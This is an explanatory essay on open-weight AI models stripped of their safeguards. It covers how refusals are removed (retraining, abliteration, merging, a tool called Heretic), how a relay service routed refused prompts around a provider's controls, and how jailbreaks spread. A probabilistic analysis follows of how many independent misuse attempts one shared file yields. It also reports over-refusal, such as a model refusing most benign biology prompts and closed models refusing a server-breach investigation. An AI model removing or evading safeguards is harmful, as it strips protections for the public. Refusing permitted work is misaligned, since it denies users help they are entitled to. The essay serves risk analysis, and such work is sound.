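# Publicly shared AI models without safeguards, and how many independent misuse attempts they produce

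## Open-weight models, their safeguards and the versions without them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Examples of open-weight models include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and DeepSeek's models. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, stays on servers that its provider controls, and users can only send it requests.

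Developers usually train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests before they publish it. Anyone can then change the file to remove the refusals and publish the modified version, and many people do. People mostly share or sell these stripped models under the label "uncensored". Thousands of people who have never met can end up with copies of the same file.

### Weights and refusals

Training a large model is expensive, but copying it costs almost nothing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of these two open-weight models has 116.8 billion parameters and took 2.1 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time to train. The finished file is about 65 gigabytes. The smaller model's file is about 14 gigabytes, and the model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, such as a laptop. The files are this small partly because OpenAI compressed the models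 by storing most of the weights less precisely, at 4.25 bits each, where 16 bits is a common uncompressed format. Anyone can compress a model further after its release, though this lowers its quality somewhat.

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that most developers who publish weights don't publish the training code and data. This hardly matters for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter the model.

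Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, and it gains most of its knowledge this way. Post-training shapes how it uses that knowledge and teaches it to refuse some requests. People write or rate sample answers, marking which requests the model should turn down, and training adjusts the weights until it is likely to refuse similar requests. Developers also attack their own models with prompts worded to get around refusals and train on the ones that succeed (adversarial training), though attackers keep finding new ones.

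A model's tendency to refuse can depend heavily on how a prompt is framed. *RefusalBench* (2026) measured how often models refuse prompts about biological research. Amazon's Nova Pro refused under 1 percent of them in the baseline framing and about 87 percent in one alternative framing.

A model that refuses to explain something can often still explain it once its refusals are removed, which is why misusers want to remove them. Instead of relying on refusals, a developer can keep dangerous material out of pre-training, as OpenAI did with hazardous biosecurity text for gpt-oss. Removing refusals does not give the model facts it never learned, so someone would have to teach it those facts. The *International AI Safety Report* rates data filtering as ten times as effective as defences added after training. Here, "safeguards" on its own means trained refusals, not data filtering.

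### From base model to application

A stripped model is made from a base model, the developer's original release. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs of the trade in such models, describes three general ways to make one. Retraining continues the base model's training on examples in which the model complies. Abliteration edits the weights directly, without retraining, to suppress the internal patterns that accompany a refusal. Merging blends the weights of a stripped model with those of another model, often to gain something the stripped model lacked, such as better reasoning.

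Stripping a model's safeguards changes the model file itself, whereas a jailbreak is a prompt worded to get a model to answer when it should refuse. A jailbreaker has to find wording that works, and the provider may later train the model against it. Once one person has stripped a model, others can copy the file and use it without knowing how stripping works. Stripping has also become easier. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) says reporters used a free tool called Heretic to strip Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes.

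The maker of a stripped model typically uploads it to Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Other people then repackage it in another file format, usually compressing it to run on ordinary computers. 10a Labs found that the people who strip models and the people who repackage them are mostly different, and that the repackagers work from public files without visible coordination. Some repackagers take requests from users.

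10a Labs argues that repackaging is the step that makes a model usable, because an uncompressed upload that nobody has copied elsewhere is not really available to most application developers. Many copies go on to Ollama, a program with its own model registry, from which a user or a piece of software can download and start a model with a single command. The chain ends with applications, such as chatbots or hacking tools, whose code developers share on GitHub.

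Very different people can be involved in modifying, sharing and building on a single model. Venice.ai, a business that sells access to AI models, commissioned a version of a model by the French company Mistral with the safeguards removed, which reportedly refuses about 2 percent of requests. Volunteers repackaged it in several formats. Developers on GitHub then used the model or Venice's own service to build chatbots, coding assistants, security tools and at least one clone of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals.

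Models stripped of their safeguards are modified and distributed in the same ways as other open-weight models. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), fine-tuned versions of other models account for 21 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, versions with continued pre-training for 16 percent and compressed versions for 4 percent. A further 7 percent goes to models that have been modified two or more times. Repeated modification is therefore not unusual there, and neither a file's format nor the number of times it was modified shows that its safeguards have been removed. Thousands of the stripped copies and applications are based on a few models, so they vary less than their number suggests.

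### What a closed provider can do

The provider of a closed model can log what users ask, fix a weakness for everyone at once and cut off a user's access. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases of people using Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, it banned the accounts and used what it had learned to update its safeguards. Anthropic said it could not assert any intent to harm, but in one case it knew that a researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, and it knew what they were about.

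These controls can be evaded. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, describes an intermediary platform that gave its customers access to Claude despite regional restrictions and sent the prompts Claude rejected to more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the relay networks, but the operator returned under new identities.

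Still, getting around a closed provider's controls takes effort, and each attempt may leave a trace. A downloaded model has no such controls. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it acknowledged that it could neither add protections nor revoke access if attackers retrained the model to get past its refusals. It can publish an improved version, but nobody has to install it. Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model from their sites, which the *International AI Safety Report* counts as a significant barrier for casual misusers. A determined person can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this as a problem all countries share, because the risks cross borders and a release is irreversible.

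A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can log and block users, as a closed provider can. But those users can still download the model and run it on their own computers.

The provider of a closed model can estimate how many people try to misuse it, but nobody can do this for a model that runs on private computers without an internet connection. The number of misuse attempts with models stripped of their safeguards is therefore unknown. Researchers can count downloads, copies and applications, but these are only indirect measures of misuse attempts.

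### Why people want stripped models

People also want models without safeguards for legitimate work. Security testers break into systems with the owners' permission, and a model that will not write attack code is of limited use to them. In WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, names cybersecurity research and catching bad actors as legitimate uses. Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher, adds that police may want to simulate possible attacks. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that sells access to models without safeguards through a web browser, for testing defences and AI agents. Some security firms find such models valuable, while others prefer to fine-tune existing ones. The service had no robust identity checks at its launch, so it probably could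 not tell defenders from attackers.

Fiction is another reason, much of it sexual. 10a Labs counted 92 applications for explicit role-play and storytelling, most of them small personal projects.

Another possible reason people want stripped models is irritation with models that refuse too much. In *RefusalBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 refused about 92 percent of the time on prompts that the benchmark classed as benign. The sample was small (twelve prompts, five tries each), but a biologist who faced a refusal rate anything like this would look for another tool. That tool need not be a stripped model. Mistral Large 3, with its safeguards as Mistral shipped them, refused under 1 percent of all the prompts at baseline, including the more sensitive ones. Over-refusal is therefore a good explanation of why people want permissive models but a weaker one of why they want stripped models, at least in biology.

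Some people object to safeguards on principle. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created Heretic, told NPR, in a report that WXXI News carried, that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable and that this stifles intellectual life. He sees AI models as tools and expects criminals to use them as they use other tools.

Some people do want to cause harm. The same report mentions a participant in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" model, and a cybercrime forum where one user recommended software for stripping safeguards from models to another who was planning scam calls. These are anecdotes, and the first is only the participant's own claim. 10a Labs looked more systematically at 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend stripped models. It classed 25 percent as explicitly malicious and 75 percent as ambiguous, meaning that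 they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. A language model did the sorting and no human checked its accuracy, so the 25 percent is a rough figure. It also doesn't show how many people use these applications, and criminals have good reason to keep their code off GitHub.

### A thousand strangers and one file

A misuse attempt is one actor's effort to cause harm with a model's help. Downloading the model or writing an application around it does not count as an attempt. If a thousand strangers download the same model with its safeguards removed, and each tries to cause harm with it, is that a thousand independent attempts, one attempt, or something in between?

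Two attempts are independent if knowing the outcome of one doesn't change the odds that the other succeeds. These thousand attempts are not fully independent. If the first hundred people fail because the model gets a crucial step wrong, the other nine hundred are likely to fail too, because they will ask the same model about the same step.

The thousand users all share the model's abilities and its capability limit, the hardest task it can help with. They also share its errors and the gaps in its knowledge. For example, gpt-oss-120b learned from data that ended in June 2024, so it has no later facts unless users supply them. The refusals are missing for everyone, so no user is stopped where another gets through with a better excuse. All of them gain access to the file when it is released, so their attempts may cluster in time even though nobody coordinates them.

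People who try to misuse these models have different motives, such as money or revenge, and some will lose interest after an evening. Their budgets and equipment differ. Their skill varies widely, and more skilled people are more likely to notice a wrong answer and work around it. They also choose different targets, some of which are better defended, for example because they have installed last month's security updates.

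The division between factors that misuse attempts share and factors that vary between them is not exact. A model usually chooses its words with some randomness, so two people who ask the same question can get answers of different quality, and one of them may be running a slightly worse compressed copy. Conversely, thousands of targets may rely on the same software, so that a single repair protects them all, and a good public guide can give many beginners the same skills.

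The thousand attempts therefore amount to somewhere between one and a thousand independent attempts, depending on what decides success. If the hard part is something the model either can or cannot supply, the attempts will tend to succeed or fail together. If almost any model would do, and the outcome depends on the attacker's patience and the victim's defences, the attempts will be much closer to independent.

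## How many independent attempts a shared model leaves

Suppose that N people each try once to cause the same harm, and that each attempt succeeds with probability p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With 1,000 attempts that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent. The expected number of successes, N × p, is one. This is the average over many imagined repetitions of the whole situation. In 37 percent of them nobody succeeds, and in others two or three people do.

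Some published models of bioterrorism treat would-be attackers this way, as many independent actors. The formula gives a different result when all the attackers depend on the same file.

### One model that may not be good enough

Suppose the thousand people all use one stripped model, which is adequate if it can help with the hardest step of the task. Nobody knows in advance whether it can, but suppose the chance is 10 percent. If the model is adequate, each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, and the rest fail for reasons that vary between attempts, such as a lack of skill or a well-defended target. If the model is inadequate, every attempt fails. These numbers are invented because nobody knows the real ones.

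Taken alone, each attempt has the same chance as before, since 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The expected number of successes is therefore still one. But the chance of at least one success is now

0.1 × (1 − 0.99^1000) ≈ 0.1

A thousand attempts are practically certain to include a success if the model is adequate, and will include none if it isn't. Sharing the model cuts the chance of at least one success from 63 percent to 10 percent. The average number of successes is still one, so when there are any, there are about ten.

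The effective number of attempts, n, is the number of independent attempts that would give the same chance of at least one success. Here, 1 − 0.999^n = 0.1, so n is about 105. A thousand people with the same file are as likely to produce a success as about 105 people working independently.

Most of the thousand attempts add very little, because earlier failures are evidence that the model is inadequate. After 100 failures, the chance that it is adequate has dropped from 10 percent to about 4 percent. After 500, it is below 0.1 percent, and the remaining attempts are almost certainly futile. Ten attempts are therefore equivalent to nearly ten independent ones, a hundred to 65, and either a thousand or a million to 105. The chance of any success can't exceed the 10 percent chance that the model is adequate, however many people download it.

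The direction of this effect doesn't depend on the invented numbers. As the success rate per attempt rises, the chance of at least one success climbs quickly and then flattens, because it cannot pass 100 percent. When the shared model turns out to be good, much of the extra success goes into a second, fifth or tenth success and not into the first. If the average success rate stays fixed, uncertainty that all attempts share therefore lowers the chance of any success and raises the chance of many. (Mathematicians will recognise Jensen's inequality.)

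### Why a correlation of 0.009 matters

A shortcut for calculating the effective number comes from opinion surveys. To save travel, interviewers often visit several households in the same village. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so twenty answers from one village carry less information than twenty answers from twenty villages. The survey statistician Leslie Kish coined the term "design effect" for the factor by which such a design increases the variance of an average, a measure of its uncertainty.

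The same reasoning works for any group of events that tend to turn out alike. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply it to AI systems that audit other AI systems. Let ρ be the pairwise correlation, which measures how closely the success of one attempt is associated with the success of another, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). If every pair among N attempts has correlation ρ, the variance of the share that succeed is

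[p(1 − p) / N] × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For n independent attempts the variance is p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective number ≈ N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As N grows, this approaches 1/ρ. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that with a correlation of 0.5, auditors that share a model are worth at most two independent ones, however many there are.

When all attempts have the same average chance p, ρ equals (r − p)/(1 − p), where r is the chance that one attempt succeeds given that another has. In the invented example, one success proves that the model is adequate, so r is 0.01. That makes ρ about 0.009, and the formula gives 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.009), or about 100. This differs slightly from 105 because the formula matches the variance of the success rate, while 105 matches the chance of at least one success.

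A correlation of 0.009 matters here because each attempt is correlated with 999 others, so the formula multiplies ρ by 999. The correlation is negligible only if it is far below 1/N, which is 0.001 for a thousand attempts. Correlations between rare events are usually small, even when one event makes another much more likely. Here one success raises the chance of another tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, but ρ is still under 0.01.

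The shortcut can be badly wrong, though. If each attempt has a 0.00099 chance of success, except for a one in 100,000 chance that the model is so good that everybody succeeds, the correlation is about 0.01 and the formula gives an effective number of 91. Yet the chance of at least one success is still 63 percent, so the true effective number is about 990. Nearly all the correlation comes from the one in 100,000 case, which has almost no effect on the chance that anyone succeeds. The formula is a fair approximation when the shared factor usually makes every attempt fail. For a rare catastrophe, it is safer to calculate the chance of any success directly.

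### Ten models instead of one

Suppose the same thousand attempts are split equally among ten models, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being adequate. The hundred attempts with any one model produce at least one success with probability 0.1 × (1 − 0.99^100), or 6.3 percent. For all ten models together, the chance is 1 − (1 − 0.063)^10, or 48 percent. The expected number of successes is still one, but the effective number of attempts rises to about 655.

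Real users don't spread themselves evenly. The effective number of sources corrects for this: it is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of each source. (Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how concentrated a market is.) Ten equally popular models count as ten sources. If one model has 70 percent of the attempts and nine others split the rest equally, the ten count as only two. Writing K for the effective number of sources, and assuming that only attempts with the same model are correlated, the shortcut becomes

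effective number of attempts ≈ N / (1 + (N/K − 1)ρ)

This formula reduces to the earlier one when K = 1. With K = 10 it gives about 530, well below the 655 from direct calculation.

K understates the importance of the less popular models. K is two both in the 70 percent case and with two equally popular models, but the chance of any success is 31 percent in the first case and would be only 19 percent in the second. The first few dozen attempts with a model largely establish whether it is adequate, so a model that only 33 people use adds more to the chance of a success than its small share of attempts would imply.

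All this assumes that whether one model is adequate is independent of whether another is. If the ten models were trained on much the same text, they may lack the same facts. If they are either all adequate or all inadequate, the chance of any success goes back to 10 percent, as if there were one model. Measurements of how often different AI models make the same mistakes help to estimate where a real case falls between 10 and 48 percent.

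### Fifty people without a shared file

So far the number of attempts has been fixed at a thousand, but publishing a stripped model also changes how many people try. Suppose nobody had published one, and only 50 people had each obtained a different compliant model. With the same probabilities as before, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9 percent, and the expected number of successes is 0.05.

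Compared with that world, the shared file doubles the chance of at least one success and multiplies the expected number of successes by twenty. Each attempt with it adds about a tenth as much to the effective number as an independent attempt would, but there are twenty times as many attempts. The low effective number therefore doesn't mean that sharing makes the world safer.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that only 50 people would have obtained separate models. If 200 had, the chance of any success would have been 18 percent, higher than with the shared file. The two chances are equal at about 105 people, the effective number of independent attempts, while the expected numbers of successes are equal at 1,000 people. Nobody can observe how many people would have found a model if the file had never been published, but it is hard to believe that many of them would have had separate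 sources. People who each remove the safeguards from the same base model still depend on the information in that model.

### Which measure suits which harm

| Situation | Expected successes | Chance of at least one | Chance of four or more | Effective number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent attempts | 1 | 63% | 1.9% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 attempts, one shared model | 1 | 10% | 9.9% | 105 |
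| 1,000 attempts, ten separate models | 1 | 48% | 6.2% | 655 |
| 50 attempts, fifty separate models | 0.05 | 4.9% | under one in a million | 50 |

When a single success would be a catastrophe, the chance of at least one success matters most. Correlation between attempts has its largest effect on this chance, and an estimate that treats them as independent can be several times too high.

For a frequent harm such as fraud, the relevant quantity is the expected total, meaning how many people lose money and how much. This total is N × p whether or not the attempts are independent, so someone estimating yearly losses from scams needs to know how many people try and how often they succeed, but can ignore the correlation ρ.

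The spread in the number of attacks matters when harms are worse together than one at a time. Suppose a country's emergency teams can deal with three attacks at once. A thousand independent attempts would overwhelm them 1.9 percent of the time, and a thousand attempts with one shared model would do so 9.9 percent of the time. The average number of attacks is the same in both cases, but the standard deviation rises from about 1 to about 3.2 with the shared model. So attempts with the shared model are less likely than independent attempts to cause any attack at all, but about five times as likely to cause more than the teams can handle. Which risk is worse depends on how one judges the harm.

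### Common causes in engineering

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear power plants have long dealt with shared causes of failure, because a plant's backup equipment is only useful if it doesn't all fail together. If two emergency generators each fail to start once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000. But if a tenth of each generator's failures come from something that disables both, such as contaminated fuel, both fail about once in 900. The share of a component's failures that have a common cause, here a tenth, is called the beta factor.

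Ghanem and Al-Bander carry the beta factor over to AI auditors, and their equations also fit misuse attempts. Let γ be the chance that a common cause makes everyone fail, and q the chance that an attempt fails when the common cause is absent. Then

ρ = γ(1 − q) / (γ + (1 − γ)q)

In the shared model example, γ, the chance that the model is inadequate, is 0.9, and q is 0.99. The correlation ρ is again 0.009. The beta factor is γ divided by the overall failure rate, 0.9/0.999, or about 90 percent. So nine in ten failures have a common cause even though the correlation is below one percent. This is another reason to distrust a small ρ as a sign of independence.

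Attempts may share more than one cause of failure. If each shared component c independently makes everyone fail with probability γ_c, the combined γ is 1 minus the product of all the terms (1 − γ_c). If all thousand attackers also rely on one software flaw, and the software's maker has a 50 percent chance of repairing it first, γ is 1 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95. If the average chance of success per attempt is still 0.001, the chance that anyone succeeds falls to 5 percent, and about twenty people succeed if anyone does.

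Safety engineers usually regard correlation between safeguard failures as bad, because layered safeguards work as long as one of them holds. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time, where disaster strikes only if all ten fail. The chance of disaster is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and 10 percent if they are perfectly correlated. But perfect correlation also lowers the chance that at least one safeguard fails, from 65 percent to 10 percent. For the same reason, correlation between attacks helps the defender when one successful attack is enough to do the damage.

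### People who never met and made the same mistakes

Using separate sources does not guarantee independence. The classic evidence comes from software, where engineers had hoped to build reliable systems by having several teams write the same program and using the majority output. This approach assumes that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random test cases.

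The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But more than one program failed on 1,255 tests, and eight programs failed on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, we would expect more than one to fail on only about 126 tests, given their individual failure rates.

The students had made some of the same errors. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of the two cases. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, the first did too. A common teacher could not explain the pattern, because in the preliminary analysis every shared fault turned up at both universities.

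Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalizing from their experiment because they had tested one small application and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) cites two 2026 preprints in which researchers repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and found that the agents' programs also often failed together.

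The usual explanation, which Ghanem takes from the reliability theorists Eckhardt and Lee, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. The chance that two programs both fail is the product of their separate failure rates plus a covariance, which is positive when the same inputs are hard for both. Suppose that 1 input in 100 is hard, that each program fails on half of the hard inputs, and that neither fails on the rest. Each then fails on 0.5 percent of all inputs. If these failures were independent, both programs would fail on 0.0025 percent of inputs, but they actually both fail on 0.25 percent, a hundred times as many.

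For misuse, this means that people may fail at a difficult step whether they use unrelated models or no model at all. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge the same limit in their equations, which set the correlation to zero when auditors share no components. In reality, some correlation would remain. The 48 percent figure for ten separate models is therefore optimistic from the attackers' point of view, even before considering how the models were trained.

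### When a worse model adds more

A second source can be worth having even if it is worse than the first. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved a version of this for hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, picking in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that picks second gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm uses its own recruiter, it gets the top choice from an independent ranking, unless the other firm has already hired that person.

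The theorem holds under two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, a firm that picks second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however good the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer whatever the other does, even though the two firms together would hire better people if neither used it.

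Something similar happens if half of the thousand attackers move to a second model that has a 5 percent chance of being adequate, compared with 10 percent for the first. The expected number of successes falls from 1 to 0.75 because the attackers now have worse tools on average. But the chance of at least one success rises from 10 percent to 14 percent, because the second model may be adequate when the first is not. Each attacker who wants to succeed should still pick the better model, though if they all do, it is less likely that anyone succeeds than if they split between the two.

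The theorem itself doesn't carry over to misuse, because the firms it describes compete for the same candidates, while attackers mostly don't compete for victims. The size of the effect also varies. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper bound on the loss in one type of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

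### When skill matters more than the model

The main objection is that the shared model may hardly matter. If differences in skill, equipment and targets decide who succeeds, ρ is close to zero and a thousand attempts amount to about a thousand independent ones.

Differences between people are not enough to make the attempts independent, however. In the example of the shared model, 99 attempts in 100 fail for individual reasons even when the model is adequate. The results would hardly change if exactly one user in a hundred had the necessary skill and always succeeded with an adequate model. Skill would then decide almost entirely which users of an adequate model succeed, but it would not help anyone if the model were inadequate. Such differences are why ρ is only 0.009, which is still enough to reduce a thousand attempts to the equivalent of about a hundred independent ones.

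The objection works if skilled people can succeed without an adequate model. Let a be the chance that the model is adequate, g the success rate with an adequate model and b the success rate with an inadequate one. The average success rate p is then ag + (1 − a)b, and

ρ = a(1 − a)(g − b)² / (p(1 − p))

The earlier example had g = 0.01 and b = 0. If people instead succeed at a rate of 0.0019 with an adequate model and 0.0009 with an inadequate one, the average is still 0.001, but ρ falls to 0.00009, a hundredth of its earlier value. The chance of at least one success is 62 percent, almost the same as under full independence, and the effective number of attempts is about 965.

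If an inadequate model is no better than ordinary public sources, the difference g − b is the uplift from an adequate one. The formula squares this difference, so the correlation shrinks much faster than the uplift. A model can therefore do a lot of harm while creating almost no correlation. In the last example, an adequate model more than doubles expected successes, from 0.9 to 1.9 per thousand attempts, but the attempts remain nearly independent. The objection is therefore strongest for tasks that people can already do without help.

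Past records will rarely show whether attempts at a task are independent or all depend on the shared model being adequate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that for extremely reliable software no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, because the failures are too rare. Successful attempts at catastrophe are similarly rare. A hundred attempts with the shared model would have a 90 percent chance of all failing if they were independent and a 94 percent chance if they all depended on the model being adequate, so a record of a hundred failures would do little to show which is true. Testing whether the model can do the hard step, and how far people get without it, would be more informative.

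## Llama 3.1 before and after stripping: what all users of one version share

Llama 3.1 8B is a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. In 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works against terrorist activity online, tested the original and a version stripped of its safeguards. The original scored 97 out of 100 on the organization's safety scale and the stripped version scored about 3, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

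The score concerns refusals only, so finding out whether users of the stripped version also share good or bad answers takes other evidence.

### The test and its pass mark

The Llama result comes from the second edition of the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, published in October 2026. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) describes how researchers sent each model 627 requests that someone planning an attack would need answered. The score measures how consistently a model refuses, with each refusal weighted by the severity of the subject. A model fails if it scores below 90 or gives even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject.

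LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that researchers tested 162 models and ranked 134 of them. Only two, both Anthropic's, passed. Of the other ranked models, 81 gave a complete answer and 51 gave useful advice, so the original Llama 3.1 8B did not pass, despite its score of 97.

Failing a model for a single bad answer is strict when there are hundreds of requests. A model that gave a complete answer to one request in a thousand would have a 47 percent chance of doing so at least once in 627 tries. The score is therefore a better guide than the pass mark to how often a model helps.

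All 13 stripped models failed. Open-weight models with their safeguards intact scored about as well as closed ones, so the difference comes from stripping the safeguards, not from publishing the weights. A high score before stripping does not protect a model either. Falcon3-7B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, scored 99 and refused to help make a fake charity for a terrorist group look legitimate, but its stripped version listed twelve tactics for doing so.

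Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that people should not equate "abliterated" with "harmful", because models also refuse useful requests. Hugging Face used Chinese open-weight models to investigate a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents, after advanced closed models misclassified the work as an attack and refused to help. A model with a low score on the benchmark will help a terrorist who asks, but the score doesn't measure who uses the model.

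The first edition of the benchmark, a pilot from July 2026, covered 27 models and almost 2,500 prompts. According to Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), two stripped models complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. Across all the models, 57 percent of responses were full refusals. Another 15 percent opened with a refusal and then supplied the content, which the organization calls hedged compliance. The prompts covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on the researchers' list. The researchers asked each question once, in English, with no follow-up, so more persistent users might have got more out of the models.

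### Two broader samples

Two studies tested more stripped models on a wider range of harms. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found that unmodified models complied with 19.2 percent of unsafe requests on average and modified ones with 80.0 percent. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured rates of 23.12 percent for models with safeguards and 69.29 percent for "uncensored" ones.

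Sokhansanj chose 20 modified models from a collection of 8,608 on Hugging Face, taking one per model family and favouring large and recent ones, and compared them with five unmodified models. Each model received 50 requests, on subjects ranging from criminal instructions to election disinformation. GPT-5 classified the answers, and its labels matched Sokhansanj's own judgement of compliance in 99.7 percent of a sample of 300. Partial answers counted as compliance, but nonsense and software errors did not.

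Lin and colleagues tested 84 uncensored and 22 censored models with 55 requests, five from each of eleven categories of harm. They counted a response as compliant if it contained none of 227 phrases typical of refusals. Under this rule, garbled responses count as compliant and hedged compliance usually counts as refusal. The uncensored models had a compliance rate of 69.29 percent, but this doesn't measure the effect of removing safeguards alone, because their definition of "uncensored" also covers models that never had safeguards, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1. The rate ranged from 40 percent for adult content to 89 percent for malware.

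Neither average compares each stripped model with its own original, so differences between base models may explain part of the gap. The Llama comparison avoids this problem but covers only one base model. All the gaps are in the same direction and are too large for the differences in method to explain.

In both studies, the models without safeguards still failed to comply with at least a fifth of the requests, perhaps because some edits were incomplete. If a stripped version still refuses requests on a particular subject, everyone who uses it for that subject will run into the same refusal.

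### When refusals stop some attempts and not others

In the pilot, refusals depended partly on wording. For the same technical content, models complied with 17 percent of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42 percent when the user claimed to be doing research. If these averages include the two stripped models, which complied almost regardless of wording, the figures for the other models are about 11 and 38 percent.

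In October, a self-declared terrorist got a usable response just under 2 percent of the time and a self-declared safety researcher 16.9 percent, both lower than in July. These figures probably leave out the stripped models, which would have raised the terrorist's rate well above 2 percent. The set of models and the number of requests had both changed since July, so the lower figures don't show that safeguards had improved.

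A stripped model answers nearly everyone, whatever reason they give, and this changes how many independent attempts a thousand people make. Suppose again that they all use a model with a 10 percent chance of being adequate, and that each person succeeds 1 percent of the time if it is. If the model still has its safeguards and answers 17 percent of requests, the success rate with an adequate model drops from 1 percent to 0.17 percent, assuming each person asks once and refusals are independent.

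| Share of requests answered | Expected successes | Chance of at least one | Effective number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (harmful purpose stated) | 0.17 | 8.2% | about 500 |
| 42% (research claimed) | 0.42 | 9.9% | about 250 |
| 100% (stripped model) | 1 | 10% | 105 |

Stripping the model multiplies the expected number of successes by about six. With a thousand people trying, the chance of at least one success rises only from 8.2 to 10 percent, because if the model is adequate, someone will probably succeed even with the refusals in place. With ten people, it rises almost sixfold, from 0.17 to 0.96 percent. Refusals therefore reduce the chance of any success by a larger proportion when fewer people try.

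The correlation ρ also rises about sixfold, from 0.0015 to 0.009. Refusals that depend on wording add luck that differs from person to person. Without them, the outcome depends more on the model's ability, which all its users share. The effective number of attempts therefore falls, but the danger grows because each attempt is now about six times as likely to succeed.

Real refusals aren't fully independent. Everyone who asks about explosives, for example, faces the same high refusal rate. Models in the pilot refused about 80 percent of those requests, but only about a third of requests about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or buying firearms.

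People also rephrase a request after a refusal. If ten wordings each had an independent 17 percent chance of working, 84 percent of people would get an answer from at least one. The true figure is probably lower, because a model that refuses one wording is more likely to refuse the next. Even so, stripping makes less difference as users become more persistent.

### Jailbreaks spread too

A jailbreak can spread through a forum as easily as a file can, and everyone who copies it gets past the same refusals. While it works, its users are in much the same position as people all using the same stripped model.

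How long the weakness lasts differs, because a provider can repair it or even withdraw the whole model. According to Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went offline within days, reportedly over a single jailbreak method.

Suppose the thousand people use a jailbreak that works every time, their attempts are spread evenly over a year, and the provider fixes the weakness after two weeks. About 38 attempts come before the fix. If the rest fail, the chance of at least one success is 3.2 percent, compared with 10 percent for the stripped model. The fix is also a common cause, because it stops all later users at once.

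The provider has to notice a jailbreak before repairing it, and some users will find another. A repair also doesn't change a copy of Llama 3.1 that someone downloaded in 2024, so a jailbreak that works on that copy will keep working. For such copies the objection is mostly right, and the only advantage of stripping is that nobody needs to find a prompt that works.

### Errors that come with the file

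Stripping alters weights that the model also uses for other things, so it can make the model worse for everyone who uses that version.

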